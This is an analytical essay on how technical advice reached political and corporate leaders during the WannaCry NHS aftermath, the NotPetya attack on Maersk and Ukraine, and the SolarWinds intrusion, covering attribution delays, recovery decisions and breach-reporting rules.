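Rudd became the government's public voice. Hunt was seen so little over the weekend that a Sky News interviewer asked Rudd whether somebody had locked him in a cupboard. After Saturday's COBR meeting, she said the attack had hit 48 trusts, all but six were back to normal and 97 per cent of trusts were "working as normal", according to BBC News' *NHS 'robust' after cyber-attack*. She added, "We think we have the right preparedness in place", according to City A.M.'s *Almost all NHS systems hit in global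 ransomware attack have now recovered*.

Rudd's figures were too optimistic. On Sunday NHS England was still describing hospitals that relied on workarounds. The disruption eventually reached 80 trusts, and cancellations continued all week. Rudd may have repeated exactly what her advisers told her, because the count depended on trusts reporting their own problems, and more did so over the following days. Trusts that had cut their connections were also harder to hear from. But no published record shows whether anyone warned her that the count was incomplete. Her claim about preparedness was harder to excuse, because the department had never tested its plan locally.

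Ministers also gave the public a misleading explanation. Rudd expressed disappointment that some trusts still used Windows XP, an old version that Microsoft no longer routinely patched. On Sunday the Defence Secretary, Michael Fallon, said the government had warned trusts about it, according to Digital Health News' *One in five NHS trusts were hit by Friday’s cyber-attack*. But most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, for which a patch had been available since March. XP was a weakness, especially in scanners and other medical equipment, but fewer than 5 per cent of NHS devices used it, a figure NHS Digital released that same weekend. There is no record of whether the ministers' advisers had got this wrong or the ministers had just repeated a familiar complaint.

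Stevens told MPs that the first 24 hours were spent finding out what was happening technically, and that the government had publicly treated the attack as a security matter. By Sunday, patients needed to know whether to turn up on Monday, and the NHS told them to keep their appointments unless they heard otherwise. This was the most useful public message of the weekend, and the NHS could send it without knowing the final number of infected trusts or who had written the worm.

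### The White House and North Korea

In Washington, Bossert spoke to reporters on Monday 15 May. *Homeland Security Advisor Tom Bossert Discusses Global Ransomware Attack*, a short notice from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, records that he highlighted the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center's role in keeping the White House informed. The center was part of that office and combined what different agencies knew about a cyber threat. This kind of arrangement is attractive because the people repairing computers do not also have to write briefings for the president. But the notice comes from the center's parent organisation and does not describe what the center told the White House or how quickly, so it is evidence that the channel existed but not that the advice was good.

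Officials were not ready to name a culprit that weekend. Lynne Owens, head of Britain's National Crime Agency, said on Saturday that she did not know whether the attackers were a sophisticated criminal network or a number of individuals. Neither description suggested a government. In December 2017 Bossert announced that the United States held North Korea responsible, and Britain also publicly blamed North Korea. The seven-month delay did not harm the hospitals, because they needed the same patch regardless of who had attacked them.

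### What changed afterwards

Health officials wrote a "Cyber Handbook", which settled that the department would lead and NHS England would coordinate the response. A trust that suspected an attack would call NHS Digital's security centre, which would assess the risk within an hour. NHS Digital set up text alerts for chief executives and IT heads in case email failed, and extended its security helpline to 24 hours a day. Trusts now had 48 hours to confirm that they had a plan for acting on a serious alert. The national bodies rehearsed a cyber incident together in December 2017.

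Smart made 22 further recommendations. One was that every trust's board should have an executive responsible for data security. He also wanted a board-level director to have the authority to order maintenance of critical systems, which addressed the reason so many patches had been delayed. Another recommendation was that NHS Digital should eventually be able to disconnect an organisation, or a whole part of the country, from the network to contain a virus. Smart told MPs that the centre could not do this lightly, since hospitals depended on one another's systems. His review recommended that NHS Digital consult local and national leaders first. In an outbreak as fast as WannaCry, that consultation could take up the time the power was meant to save, unless the leaders had agreed the conditions for disconnection beforehand.

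Progress was slower than the list suggests. By February 2018 NHS Digital had inspected 200 trusts and all had failed, though Shaw pointed out that the standard was demanding and some had failed only on patching. In April, Hillier called it "alarming" that officials had still not agreed plans for carrying out Smart's recommendations, according to Digital Health News' *PAC criticises NHS’s lack of action on WannaCry measures* (2018). UKAuthority's *Public Accounts Committee report highlights shortcomings of NHS* reports that her committee also asked for clear communication roles and secure alternatives to email. Two months earlier, Smart had assured the committee that new channels were in place.

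NotPetya, which struck six weeks after WannaCry and used the same flaw, did not affect the NHS. Neither did Bad Rabbit, another worm that autumn. Shaw credited the repairs that trusts had made after WannaCry. The repairs must have helped, but an organisation can also escape a worm that never reaches its network, and Shaw offered MPs no evidence that either worm had tried to enter a patched NHS network.

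Communication had improved too. Flynn said that NHS Digital sent out a notice about NotPetya within an hour, telling organisations that it knew of the threat and had no reports of any NHS victims. NHS Digital had withheld this kind of incomplete but useful message on 12 May. But NotPetya was an easy test, because email was working and nobody in the NHS was under attack. Later attacks, such as those on the software company Advanced in 2022 and the pathology provider Synnovis in 2024, seriously disrupted NHS services, but each began at a single supplier. They show that the health service remained vulnerable, but provide little evidence about whether the text alerts and the handbook would work while a worm was spreading between hospitals.

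## NotPetya, 2017

NotPetya was destructive malware that spread out of Ukraine on Tuesday 27 June 2017 and disabled computers in at least 65 countries. It displayed a ransom demand, so most people at first took it for ransomware, although paying could not recover the data. The White House later put the damage at $10 billion. In February 2018 Britain, the United States and several allies blamed the Russian military. One of the worst-hit companies was A.P. Moller-Maersk, a Danish group that handled nearly a fifth of the world's container shipping. Its executives have since talked about the attack more openly than those of most other victims.

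### The tax software update

The malware entered through M.E.Doc, a tax-filing program made by a small Kyiv firm and used by about 80 per cent of Ukrainian businesses. *NotPetya*, a Columbia University teaching case (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), reports that the attackers stole an employee's password and exploited a server that nobody had updated for four years. They then hid a backdoor in the program's updates. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), which reconstructs the attack on Maersk from public sources, dates the infected update to 22 June. Nothing visible happened until 27 June, the day before a Ukrainian national holiday.

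Inside an organisation, the malware spread through the same Windows flaw as WannaCry. It also copied the passwords of people who had logged in to an infected machine and used them to enter other machines, so it could infect computers that had the patch. Adam Banks, Maersk's chief technology and information officer, said in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief* that the company had installed the patch. But an administrator with access to the whole network had logged on to the M.E.Doc server the day before the attack. Banks said the malware used that one password to infect 55,000 computers in seven minutes.

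An infected computer restarted and displayed a fake message that Windows was repairing its disk. Switching the machine off at that point could still save the files, but the message said not to. After the encryption finished, the screen showed a note demanding $300 in Bitcoin.

### Ransomware without a key

The program resembled Petya, ransomware from 2016, and many people assumed it was a new version. Matt Suiche, of the security company Comae, corrected this on Wednesday 28 June in *Petya.2017 is a wiper not a ransomware* (Suiche, 2017), which compared how the two programs altered the start of a disk. The 2016 program saved what it changed and could restore it, while the new one overwrote 18 blocks without keeping a copy. Suiche called the new program a wiper, meaning malware that destroys data.

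Part of this evidence was weak because, as Suiche acknowledged, the overwritten blocks held nothing important on most machines. A few hours later, the Russian security company Kaspersky reached the same conclusion from stronger evidence. The "installation key" on the victim's screen, which the attackers would have needed to unlock the machine, was just random characters. SiliconANGLE's *Petya attack wasn’t actually ransomware. It was something far worse* (2017) reported the correction that evening. In a Thursday webinar covered by Threatpost, Suiche added that an error in the encryption code would have stopped any key from working.

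Analysts in Kyiv may have realised before Suiche that the ransom demand was a ruse. Andy Greenberg, a *Wired* journalist who spent about nine months investigating the attack, told the podcast Darknet Diaries that Oleksiy Yasinskiy and his colleagues at the Ukrainian firm ISSP reached this conclusion within hours. Yasinskiy was helping Oschadbank, a large bank that had lost about 90 per cent of its computers. It is not clear whether anyone outside Ukraine heard about the analysts' conclusion before Suiche published.

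Mistaking NotPetya for ransomware mattered most for advice on whether to pay. Victims had to email proof of payment to the attackers, and the German company that hosted the address had closed it. The closure did not harm the victims, since the attackers had no working key to send, and it gave them another reason not to pay. But *The inside story of the Maersk NotPetya ransomware attack* (Cluley) reposts a podcast dated 29 June in which security commentators still called the program ransomware and worried that victims had lost the option of paying. One commentator also told listeners to stop clicking on malicious attachments, which is sound general advice, although there was no evidence that this attack had come by email.

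Waiting for a decryption key could have been a more expensive mistake than paying the $300 ransom. The 2016 Petya could reverse its changes, so a company that believed it had been hit by a new version might reasonably have kept its encrypted disks and waited for researchers to find a cure. Banks said he had to choose between rebuilding and waiting for the antivirus companies, and that rebuilding saved eight to ten days. He also said Microsoft had broken the encryption, which is hard to reconcile with Suiche's findings. But each machine would have needed separate treatment, so the method would not have helped Maersk even if it worked. It is not known how long other victims waited.

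Suiche thought a state was responsible. He argued that the ransom note was a lure, meant to make journalists write about mysterious hackers, and pointed to earlier attacks on Ukraine's power grid. Governments eventually agreed that a state was responsible. But on 28 June the code showed only that the data could not be recovered, which might have been a careless criminal's mistake. Officials had suspected Iraq on similar circumstantial grounds in 1998 and had been wrong. Kaspersky's Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade was more careful. He called the attack sabotage because nobody could decrypt the files, and left it to others to speculate about whether that was intentional. On the evening of 28 June, an adviser could likewise have told a minister or chief executive not to pay or wait for a key, and that the attacker was not yet known.

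Researchers at the security company Cybereason had found that a file named "perfc" in the Windows folder stopped the malware from encrypting that computer. Guerrero-Saade was also cautious about this popular remedy. He warned that the attackers could change the file name in a second wave, and he didn't want to give administrators a false sense of security.

### Maersk's first hours

Accounts of what happened inside Maersk come from the company's short statements at the time, its executives' conference talks over the following years, and Greenberg's interviews with staff for an article and a book, *Sandworm*. Steinberg and colleagues rely heavily on Greenberg's reporting, so their agreement with him is not independent confirmation.

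Greenberg's description of headquarters, which Cybereason's *Malicious Life Podcast* quotes, begins with an IT administrator in Copenhagen whom he calls Henrik Jensen. Jensen's computer restarted, and he assumed the central IT department had done it without warning him. Then he looked up and saw every other screen in the room going black. Within half an hour people were running down corridors, unplugging machines during meetings and climbing over security gates that no longer opened.

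In London, where the company ran its IT support, a visiting contractor saw the monitoring screens turn red and the laptops restart. Administrators there took nearly 30 minutes to understand what was happening and begin shouting at people to unplug, according to *Cyberattack*, another teaching case (Wesley, Dau and Roth, 2019).

Banks ordered the disconnection. According to the account he gave eight years later, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*, he was posing for company photographs on the Copenhagen waterfront when both his phones rang. The operations centre in Britain had noticed some offices suddenly logging off and others not starting work on time. Banks checked for national holidays and bad weather, then decided to shut down the whole network. He called the group's chief executive, Søren Skou, to brief him only after making that decision. Banks did not say what he told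 Skou, or whether he had formal permission to act alone.

He made the decision without knowing the cause, which took several more hours to establish. That was reasonable, because Maersk could reverse an unnecessary shutdown but not the loss of its computers. The order still came too late for most of them, because the malware had spread across the network in seven minutes, faster than anyone could have reached him. Copenhagen was the first office to go offline, and only eight of its 3,492 computers still worked. Encryption took about an hour, so staff who cut the power quickly may have saved some machines, but nobody has published a reliable count. Banks's own figures are inconsistent, since the same account gives 7,000 infected servers and a company total of only 6,200.

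The times are uncertain too. Idaho National Laboratory reports that the attack started at about 11:00 in Copenhagen and that the company's systems were down by 12:21. This fits the recollection of the chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, who remembers a call waking him in California at four in the morning, which was 13:00 in Copenhagen. Banks remembered the Copenhagen office as already empty by 11:00, which is probably an hour or two too early.

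Email, messaging and the office telephones had gone down with the network. Staff used WhatsApp and their own mobile phones, and Banks had his assistant write telephone numbers on a sheet of paper. He sent a few security analysts to a nearby café to find out whether somebody was targeting Maersk. He considered environmental activists, someone trying to disrupt the US military (his largest customer), and the Chinese government (his biggest competitor). In Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec19 Interview*, he explained that a company can direct its recovery better if it knows it is only collateral damage, because it doesn't have to prepare for every possibility. Executives at several of the worst-hit companies also contacted one another to compare responses.

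Maersk confirmed on Twitter that day that a cyberattack had brought down its systems "across multiple sites and business units", as Fortune's *Shipping Giant Maersk Suffering Global Outage After Petya Ransomware Attack* (2017) reported. Andy Powell, its security chief in 2019, said customers had loved the company for telling them what was going on "from day one", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC* report on his talk. Head office was open about the attack but could not tell lorry drivers in New Jersey what to do with their containers. Greenberg describes a queue several miles long outside Maersk's terminal there. After some hours with no word from the company, the port authority announced that the terminal would stay shut for the day.

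The next day a Maersk executive, Vincent Clerc, said the company had taken down a number of systems "as a precaution". He said Maersk had lost no data and could resume operations "right away" once it had solved the problems, according to Fortune (2017). Maersk did have backups of most of its data, but its computers were ruined. Clerc's statement would have led customers to expect a much quicker recovery than they got.

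### The rebuild

Maersk's crisis plans assumed trouble at a single site, which the managers there would handle. They didn't cover losing all the company's technology at once. Adam Banks, Maersk's head of technology, dropped the plans and copied the approach of financial firms, where senior executives stay on call day and night and meet every few hours to make decisions for the whole business. He thought the response would have been "a lot slicker" if Maersk had worked this way from the start.

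In the first three days, Maersk brought in the consulting firm Deloitte, designed a new Windows installation and decided to be as open as possible about the attack, according to Banks's talk as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC*. It therefore committed to rebuilding at about the time its staff and outside investigators fully understood the malware, which Idaho National Laboratory puts at three days after the attack. Banks called the rebuild "our choice" and did not say that Skou or the board had to approve it. How Maersk authorised the spending is not public.

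Maersk nearly failed to rebuild its network because it had lost all but one of its roughly 150 domain controllers, the servers that recorded who could use which system. Each held a copy of the same records, which protected Maersk against losing several servers but not against losing all of them at once. The remaining one survived because a power cut had taken its office offline before the attack. Staff carried its data to Britain, and the recovery team rebuilt the network from it.

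The accounts differ on several points, including where the surviving server was.

| | Company statements, 2017 | Executives' later accounts | Greenberg's reporting, as others summarise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to disconnect the network | Not given | Six to eight hours (Banks) | About two hours |
| Surviving server | Not given | Lagos, Nigeria (Banks) | Ghana, with a handover in Nigeria |
| Recovery | "Right away" once the problems were solved | Ten days for the main rebuild (Snabe); three months to be fully back (Banks) | Ten days for the main rebuild; nearly two months in full |
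| Cost | $200 million to $300 million | $350 million, later $700 million (Banks) | Staff thought $300 million too low |

Maersk's August 2017 cost estimate appears in IBTimes UK's *'NotPetya' cyberattack cost world's largest shipping operator Maersk $300m*. Banks's higher figures may cover more items, but his total has also grown each time he has given it. His statements from 2019 are probably more reliable than those from 2025.

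He said Maersk's openness had brought it practical help. Port authorities knew why the company couldn't file customs paperwork, so they let it move goods for four weeks without clearance and file the paperwork later. Companies unaffected by the attack lent Maersk engineers.

Afterwards Maersk installed software that automatically disconnects a suspicious computer and contacts the owner later. This goes further than pre-delegated authority because containment begins without a human decision. That is sensible against malware that can do its damage in seven minutes, though mistakenly disconnecting a shipping port does far more harm than mistakenly disconnecting one laptop.

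### Warnings before the attack

In 2016, Maersk's IT staff warned that some servers still ran Windows 2000, which Microsoft no longer supported. They also said that patching was poor and that the network lacked internal barriers between offices. Senior leaders listened, and the company approved and budgeted for a security redesign.

Nobody carried out the redesign. Steinberg and colleagues attribute this to the bonuses of Maersk's IT executives, which did not depend on it. Wesley and colleagues blame the system administrators' bonuses, which rewarded keeping the existing systems running. The first explanation is more plausible, because the second implies that the administrators ignored their own warning. Either way, people with authority accepted the advice, but it failed because no one had a reason to finish the work or, apparently, to report that it had stalled.

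Banks maintained that Maersk was "not unusually weak" before the attack. He was defending his own department, but he was probably right that newer software and better patching would not have saved the company, given the stolen password. Internal barriers might have saved it. He guessed that tighter control of administrators' accounts would have limited the damage to 400 or 500 machines.

### Advice in Kyiv

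The best-documented advice in Ukraine went from private experts to company executives. Oleh Derevianko, the founder of ISSP, was driving to the country for the holiday when his phone began to light up. He stopped at a roadside restaurant and spent the afternoon calling every executive he knew, telling them to unplug everything, whatever the consequences. The advice was easier to accept than usual because the damage was plain to see. For many it came too late, since the malware had often infected most of a network before anyone could disconnect it.

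Ukraine's health ministry did better. Pavlo Bondarenko, an IT administrator there, told Greenberg he had realised early in the day that the ministry needed to go offline. Greenberg thinks this probably spared it terrible damage. He does not say whether Bondarenko had to persuade a minister or could act alone.

Ministers could see the attack for themselves. Deputy prime minister Pavlo Rozenko posted a picture of his computer while the malware was encrypting it. But almost no public record exists of what officials or outside experts told Ukraine's leaders that day, or of what those leaders decided.

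### From June to February

Ukraine's security service blamed Russia well before the allies did. Russia denied it and noted that the malware had also infected Russian computers. Britain publicly accused the Russian military on 15 February 2018, and the White House followed within hours, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation*. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Denmark made the same accusation that week, more than seven and a half months after the attack.

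The record of private advice to political leaders in London and Washington is even thinner than the record for Kyiv. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Danish shipping giant hit by Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected NotPetya malware* states that in January 2018 the CIA attributed the attack to hackers connected with Russian military intelligence. This may be when the judgement became public, so analysts could have reached it earlier. It is not known when anyone first told the prime minister or the president that Russia was responsible, how confident the advisers were, or whether any of them wanted to say so sooner.

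Three reasons for waiting are plausible, though there is no evidence of how much each one counted. The most obvious is that governments needed to be confident about who was responsible. The ransom note and the infected Russian companies both pointed away from the Russian state, and a mistaken accusation against a nuclear power would be hard to take back. Governments also wanted to act together. Segal (2018) notes in *Cyber Week in Review* that the United States had spent the previous year signalling that it would work with allies to call out countries that broke accepted rules, and six governments need time to agree on a text. Finally, intelligence agencies have to protect their sources, and the more evidence a government publishes, the more it reveals about how it obtained it. But withholding evidence also makes an accusation easier to reject, and the Kremlin's spokesman dismissed the accusations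 as "unsubstantiated and groundless".

Deterrence is one argument against waiting. Other governments could see that Russia faced no joint public accusation for more than seven months after an attack that cost foreign companies billions. The Cipher Brief's *Sanctions for NotPetya?* argued that even the February statements would do more harm than good if nothing followed, because every country would learn to expect only "a strongly worded memo". The White House promised "international consequences", but the other governments' statements did not. The deterrence argument is stronger against accusations without penalties than against late ones, because a July 2017 statement with no penalty would have had the same weakness.

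Executives like Banks wanted to know at once whether someone was targeting their companies, and they could learn this before any government named Russia. By 29 June researchers had traced the outbreak to M.E.Doc, which made it likely that a shipping company with an office in Odessa was a bystander. A government could have told companies this in the first week, along with the advice not to pay, and withheld its judgement about Russia until it was ready.

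## SolarWinds, 2020 to 2021

For much of 2020, Russian intelligence officers read email inside American companies and government departments without anyone discovering how they had got in. They had tampered with an update to Orion, a network-monitoring program made by the Texan company SolarWinds. NotPetya had also come through a software update and wrecked computers within minutes, but these intruders stole information and tried to stay hidden. The case became urgent only when the security company FireEye found the tampered update in December. Officials then had days to decide what to switch off, whom to tell and whether to name Russia. The president, who had lost the election, had about five weeks left in office.

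### The tampered update

A build process turns the source code that programmers write into the product that customers install. The intruders altered SolarWinds' build process, so the source code that its programmers could inspect looked normal. According to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021), the intruders first tested this with harmless code. From February 2020 they added a backdoor, which lets an outsider control a computer remotely. Nearly 18,000 customers received the altered updates, and those who installed them promptly were following standard security advice.

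Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, described the attack at the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021). The backdoor lay idle for 11 days so that nobody would connect its activity with the update. It then looked for nearly 50 security products and shut them down. The intruders exploited only about 100 organisations. In each, they stole passwords and other credentials, then logged in as if they were employees and read selected email and documents.

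### From FireEye's discovery to the April stand-down

FireEye noticed an intrusion in its own network in November 2020. The first clue was an extra phone registered to approve a login. FireEye, which investigates breaches at other companies, assigned almost 100 people to the case. The earliest trace of the intruders was on a server running Orion, but the staff exhausted every other lead before suspecting the update. They then had to take apart 18,000 files and more than a million lines of machine instructions to find the backdoor.

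Mandia said he spoke to intelligence and law-enforcement agencies as soon as FireEye knew of the breach. He avoided email because the intruders might have been reading it. He recalled that nobody he spoke to in government was surprised. He thought people had sensed that something was wrong on certain networks but could not find the cause. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the same hearing that his company had first heard from FireEye roughly 90 days earlier, which would be late November. Some officials and executives therefore knew of a serious intrusion about two weeks before the government ordered anyone to act, but for most of that time nobody could have told agencies which program to switch off.

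The table combines GAO's dates and those from the congressional hearings with the public announcements of the time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Oct 2019 | The intruders put harmless test code into Orion |
| Mar to June 2020 | SolarWinds released updates containing the backdoor |
| Nov 2020 | FireEye detected an intrusion in its own network |
| 8 Dec | FireEye announced its breach |
| 13 Dec | FireEye and SolarWinds disclosed the tampered update; the government issued an emergency directive |
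| 16 Dec | The National Security Council activated a Unified Coordination Group |
| 18 Dec | The group briefed members of Congress; the Secretary of State blamed Russia |
| 19 Dec | President Trump played down the hack |
| 5 Jan 2021 | Four agencies jointly called the intruders "likely Russian in origin" |
| 20 Jan | President Biden took office |
| 17 Feb | The White House gave a combined count of victims |
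| 15 Apr | The White House formally named Russia's foreign intelligence service |
| 19 Apr | The White House ended the group's surge |

The directive came from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks. It told civilian agencies to disconnect Orion or switch it off at once, and to report by noon the next day that they had done so. Congress had already given the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, the power to issue such orders, so CISA did not need the president's approval. NHS Digital had no comparable power over hospitals in 2017. CISA acted on the day the tampered update became public, even though it had only an acting director. Trump had dismissed its head, Christopher Krebs, on 17 November, after the agency vouched for the security of the election.

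When agencies switched Orion off, they lost one of the tools they used to monitor their networks just as they began searching them for intruders. Switching it off also could not remove intruders who had stolen passwords, because they no longer needed the backdoor. The intruders had reached as many as 30 per cent of the victims by other routes, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that senators cited. On 14 December, an adviser could truthfully have told a cabinet secretary that the department had shut off the backdoor, but not that the Russians were gone.

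The Unified Coordination Group was a temporary body for running the response to one major incident. It brought together the FBI, which investigated; CISA, which helped victims; and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, with support from the National Security Agency. It gave the agencies one place to meet but did not put one of them in charge. The lack of a lead agency had also troubled the Pentagon in 1998. After the change of president, Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, led the response. In February she announced that the intruders had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Smith said this was information that "frankly none of us had".

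It had taken two months to reach that count. A White House statement in April credited the FBI and the Justice Department with narrowing the worst case from 16,800 organisations to fewer than 100 exploited victims outside government. The first counts of WannaCry's victims had been too low, but the first SolarWinds number was far too high as a count of thefts because it included every organisation the intruders might have entered. An honest briefing in December could have given that number only as an upper limit.

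### The auditors' four findings

GAO, by then renamed the Government Accountability Office, reviewed the response. Its auditors read plans, joint statements and guidance, analysed the affected agencies' incident reports and after-action reviews, and interviewed officials. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) also covers intruders' exploitation of flaws in Microsoft's mail server software, Exchange, which Microsoft reported in March 2021. The White House later linked that campaign to China's Ministry of State Security. Jennifer Franks of GAO told Federal News Network that the auditors had examined how the coordination groups worked and had not done a deep forensic study of the break-ins. The findings therefore depend heavily on what agencies thought of their own performance.

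Two of the lessons were favourable. Working with private companies had made the agencies' response more efficient, and a central forum for agencies and companies had improved coordination. Both findings are plausible, but the first probably reflects the Exchange response more than the SolarWinds one, because agencies told GAO that the Exchange group had involved companies much more fully. Companies had still done a great deal in December, when FireEye found the backdoor and Microsoft and other firms took over the internet domain that the intruders used to control it. The takeover made the backdoor useless, much as Marcus Hutchins's web address had stopped WannaCry.

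The other two lessons were that sharing information between agencies was often "slow, difficult, and time consuming", and that agencies had kept very different amounts of data, which limited the evidence.

The second problem is that investigators can tell what an intruder read in May only if they have logs from May. At a joint hearing recorded in the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Weathering the Storm* (2021), Representative Jim Langevin said that Microsoft had confirmed break-ins to about 77 email accounts, and Smith thought this was in the right range. But Eleanor Holmes Norton, the delegate for Washington, put the total at the Justice Department alone at up to 3 per cent of accounts, or roughly 3,500. Langevin's figure probably covered accounts in which a log proved that someone had been inside, while Norton's covered accounts that the intruders could have opened.

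Langevin also cited a CISA alert that cloud services often kept much less security data than an agency's own servers, and that detecting some of the compromises required a more expensive Microsoft licence. He asked whether Microsoft made a profit on this. Smith replied that it was "a for-profit company" and encouraged customers to buy the better service. A secretary whose department had bought the cheaper licence might be told that there was no evidence of theft, when the department had kept no records that could show a theft.

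### Why information moved slowly

Part of the delay came from classification. When an intelligence agency learns something useful about an intruder from a secret source, it has to remove anything that would reveal the source before a company's engineers can read the rest. An official in the intelligence director's office told GAO that different classification levels had made it hard to share information among intelligence agencies, police and companies, according to FedScoop's *Federal agencies struggled to share information in SolarWinds aftermath, GAO finds*. A senior technical director at CISA said data from law enforcement had also been hard to pass on. In 1998 the National Security Council had needed the Attorney General's approval to get the facts of Solar Sunrise in writing. Warner, the Senate committee's chairman, doubted that information would ever move in real time if it went to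 the FBI, which he said was "not in the business of information sharing". But the FBI's legal powers had helped the government narrow down the victims, so leaving it out of the exchange would have had drawbacks too.

Microsoft could see that intruders had entered several agencies' email, but its contracts prohibited it from telling one part of the government about an attack on another, so its staff went to each agency and asked it to inform the others. Bennie Thompson, who chaired the House homeland security committee, complained that none of the companies at his hearing could talk to him or to CISA about malicious activity on an agency's network.

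FireEye had more freedom because it was reporting its own breach. Mandia believed the company had told every government customer before it went public. Only afterwards did it work out which of them its contracts had required it to tell.

Smith's own account suggests that the restriction did limited damage, although he made it sound absurd. Officials in one agency typically spoke to those in another within a day, and that delay made little difference when the spies had been in the networks for months. Any procedure that relied on asking a customer to pass on a message would have been useless against malware as fast as NotPetya.

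SolarWinds complained of having to report to several agencies separately. Its chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, wanted a single office to receive reports and pass them to everyone else who needed them. He had joined the company on 4 January, so he was not speaking from experience of its first calls to the government, and he could not say whether the company had believed at the time that it was legally required to report. But Mandia and George Kurtz, the head of the security company CrowdStrike, also asked for a single point of contact. They had a commercial interest in less paperwork, but they would also have to do the reporting in the next emergency while still investigating it.

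### A discovery that nobody had to report

FireEye's lawyers had advised that it had no legal duty to disclose the breach when it did, and Microsoft had concluded the same about what it knew. The government therefore learned of an intrusion into its own networks because a company chose to disclose its own breach. Governments depend on companies in the same way when an AI developer is the only party able to see what its system has done. Senator Susan Collins asked whether officials would still have been unaware of the intrusion if FireEye had said nothing. Mandia thought they would have uncovered it over time.

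Companies had good reasons to keep quiet. Smith said that about 100 had suffered this kind of attack, but only three were at the House hearing. He said companies that spoke up were asked to testify under oath. Amazon, whose servers the intruders had used, declined to appear before the Senate committee.

Mandia proposed that anyone who investigates breaches should have to send technical warnings quickly and confidentially to a single agency, with public disclosure to follow later. A company can describe an intruder's methods within a day or so, but it may need three months to establish what it has lost and whom it must tell. If one law covers both the warning and the disclosure, lawyers will hold back the warning until the investigation is over.

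Smith supported a legal duty to report but warned against making people stop to fill out forms while they were responding to an attack. Warner was open to protecting companies from lawsuits if they reported, but not if they had neglected basic security. They did not settle who should receive the reports. Smith called CISA a very strong candidate, but Warner doubted that either CISA or the FBI could pass information on fast enough.

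A warning also has to be believable. When Microsoft phoned some smaller customers to say that they were under attack, the customers assumed the call was a trick and hung up. Berkeley had reacted in much the same way to MIT's call in 1988.

The Senate hearing also showed, on a small scale, how advice can change as people pass it on. Orion did not need the internet to work, and the backdoor was harmless until it contacted its controllers. The Internal Revenue Service had put Orion on a server with no internet connection, so the backdoor there could not reach them. Senator Ron Wyden asked whether blocking unnecessary traffic with a firewall would have offered "a measure of protection". Mandia answered that it depended, and that no firewall had ever stopped his company's test attacks. Smith agreed with Mandia, Ramakrishna said yes, and Kurtz said firewalls helped but were insufficient. Senator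 Richard Burr later said that Wyden had implied a firewall would solve the problem and that the experts had said no. Wyden had asked only whether a firewall would have given some protection, and the tax agency's experience suggests that it would have against this backdoor.

### The President and the Secretary of State

On Friday 18 December, Mike Pompeo, the Secretary of State, said in an interview that "we can say pretty clearly that it was the Russians". The next day Trump wrote on Twitter that the hack was "far greater in the fake news media than in actuality". In the same message he claimed to have had a full briefing and suggested that China might be responsible. At the February hearing, Carolyn Maloney, the Democrat who chaired the House oversight committee, quoted Pompeo's remark and only the first of Trump's claims as an example of "terrible leadership".

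The contradiction may have arisen because the experts' judgement never reached the president, or reached him in a form he could not use. Alternatively, he may have heard it clearly and rejected it. Under Ikani's scheme for grading warnings, the first case would count as a failure by the people passing on the advice and the second as a decision by the president.

The evidence leans towards Trump having rejected the judgement about Russia. It had reached at least one member of the cabinet by Friday. The coordination group gave members of Congress a classified briefing by telephone the same day, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's notice of its hearing, so officials had information to present and a way to present it. Trump said he had been told everything. But any president would rather claim to be well informed, and no public record shows who briefed him, what they said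 about Russia or how sure they were. If an adviser had told him that it was probably Russia but that others were possible, he could have seized on the other possibilities. He may also have accepted the judgement in private and contradicted it for political reasons, and the two public statements do not show which of these happened.

Trump was not necessarily wrong to reject advice, so his claims need checking against what the experts later said. He had some grounds for caution about the scale, since the intruders exploited only a small fraction of the 18,000 customers who received the update. But they entered at least nine federal agencies, so his remark as a whole is hard to defend. The companies still differed on attribution two months later. Smith saw substantial evidence that Russian foreign intelligence was responsible and none pointing elsewhere. Kurtz said CrowdStrike could not corroborate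 the government's view, though it had no reason to think it wrong. A president could reasonably have said in December that the investigation was unfinished, but suggesting that China might be responsible was harder to justify. Mandia testified that the evidence was not very consistent with Chinese espionage and fitted Russia best.

Advice that never reaches the president and advice the president rejects need different remedies. If the advice never arrived, officials need a shorter route to the president, a clearer briefing or a technical expert in the room. These won't help much if the president has understood the advice and doesn't want it. In that case it is more useful to give people authority in advance, keep a written record of what the president heard, and brief others who can act, including Congress. Advisers who mistake rejection for a communications failure will keep improving the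 briefing, and those who make the opposite mistake can blame the president for ignoring a warning they never gave properly.

The technical response did not depend on Trump's opinion. CISA had issued its directive six days before his message, and the coordination group was already working. His agreement mattered more for accusing or punishing Russia. The joint statement of 5 January, issued while he was still president, called the intruders likely Russian and described their work as intelligence gathering. It came 18 days after Pompeo's interview. There is no public evidence on whether Trump's message caused that delay or the agencies needed the time. The Biden administration formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service and imposed sanctions in April.

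### The lessons and the bodies that inherited them

When the White House ended the surge on 19 April, it said that far more organisations had installed patches, fewer remained compromised, and ordinary procedures would handle the rest. It had also drawn lessons from SolarWinds and Exchange. Company executives and engineers had worked directly with officials, and Microsoft had produced a one-click tool that made it easier for victims to patch and clean up Exchange servers. CISA had found a way to track how many of those servers were still exposed, so leaders could tell whether their instructions were working. The White House also praised the FBI for narrowing the list of victims, and CISA and the National Security Agency for their technical advisories.

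These had all gone well. The White House did not mention the slow sharing and poor records that agencies described to GAO, but the following month it addressed both in an executive order. The order required officials to remove contract terms that stopped suppliers from reporting incidents, and to set rules for keeping logs. It also created a Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate major incidents, much as senators had suggested when they compared cyberattacks with air crashes.

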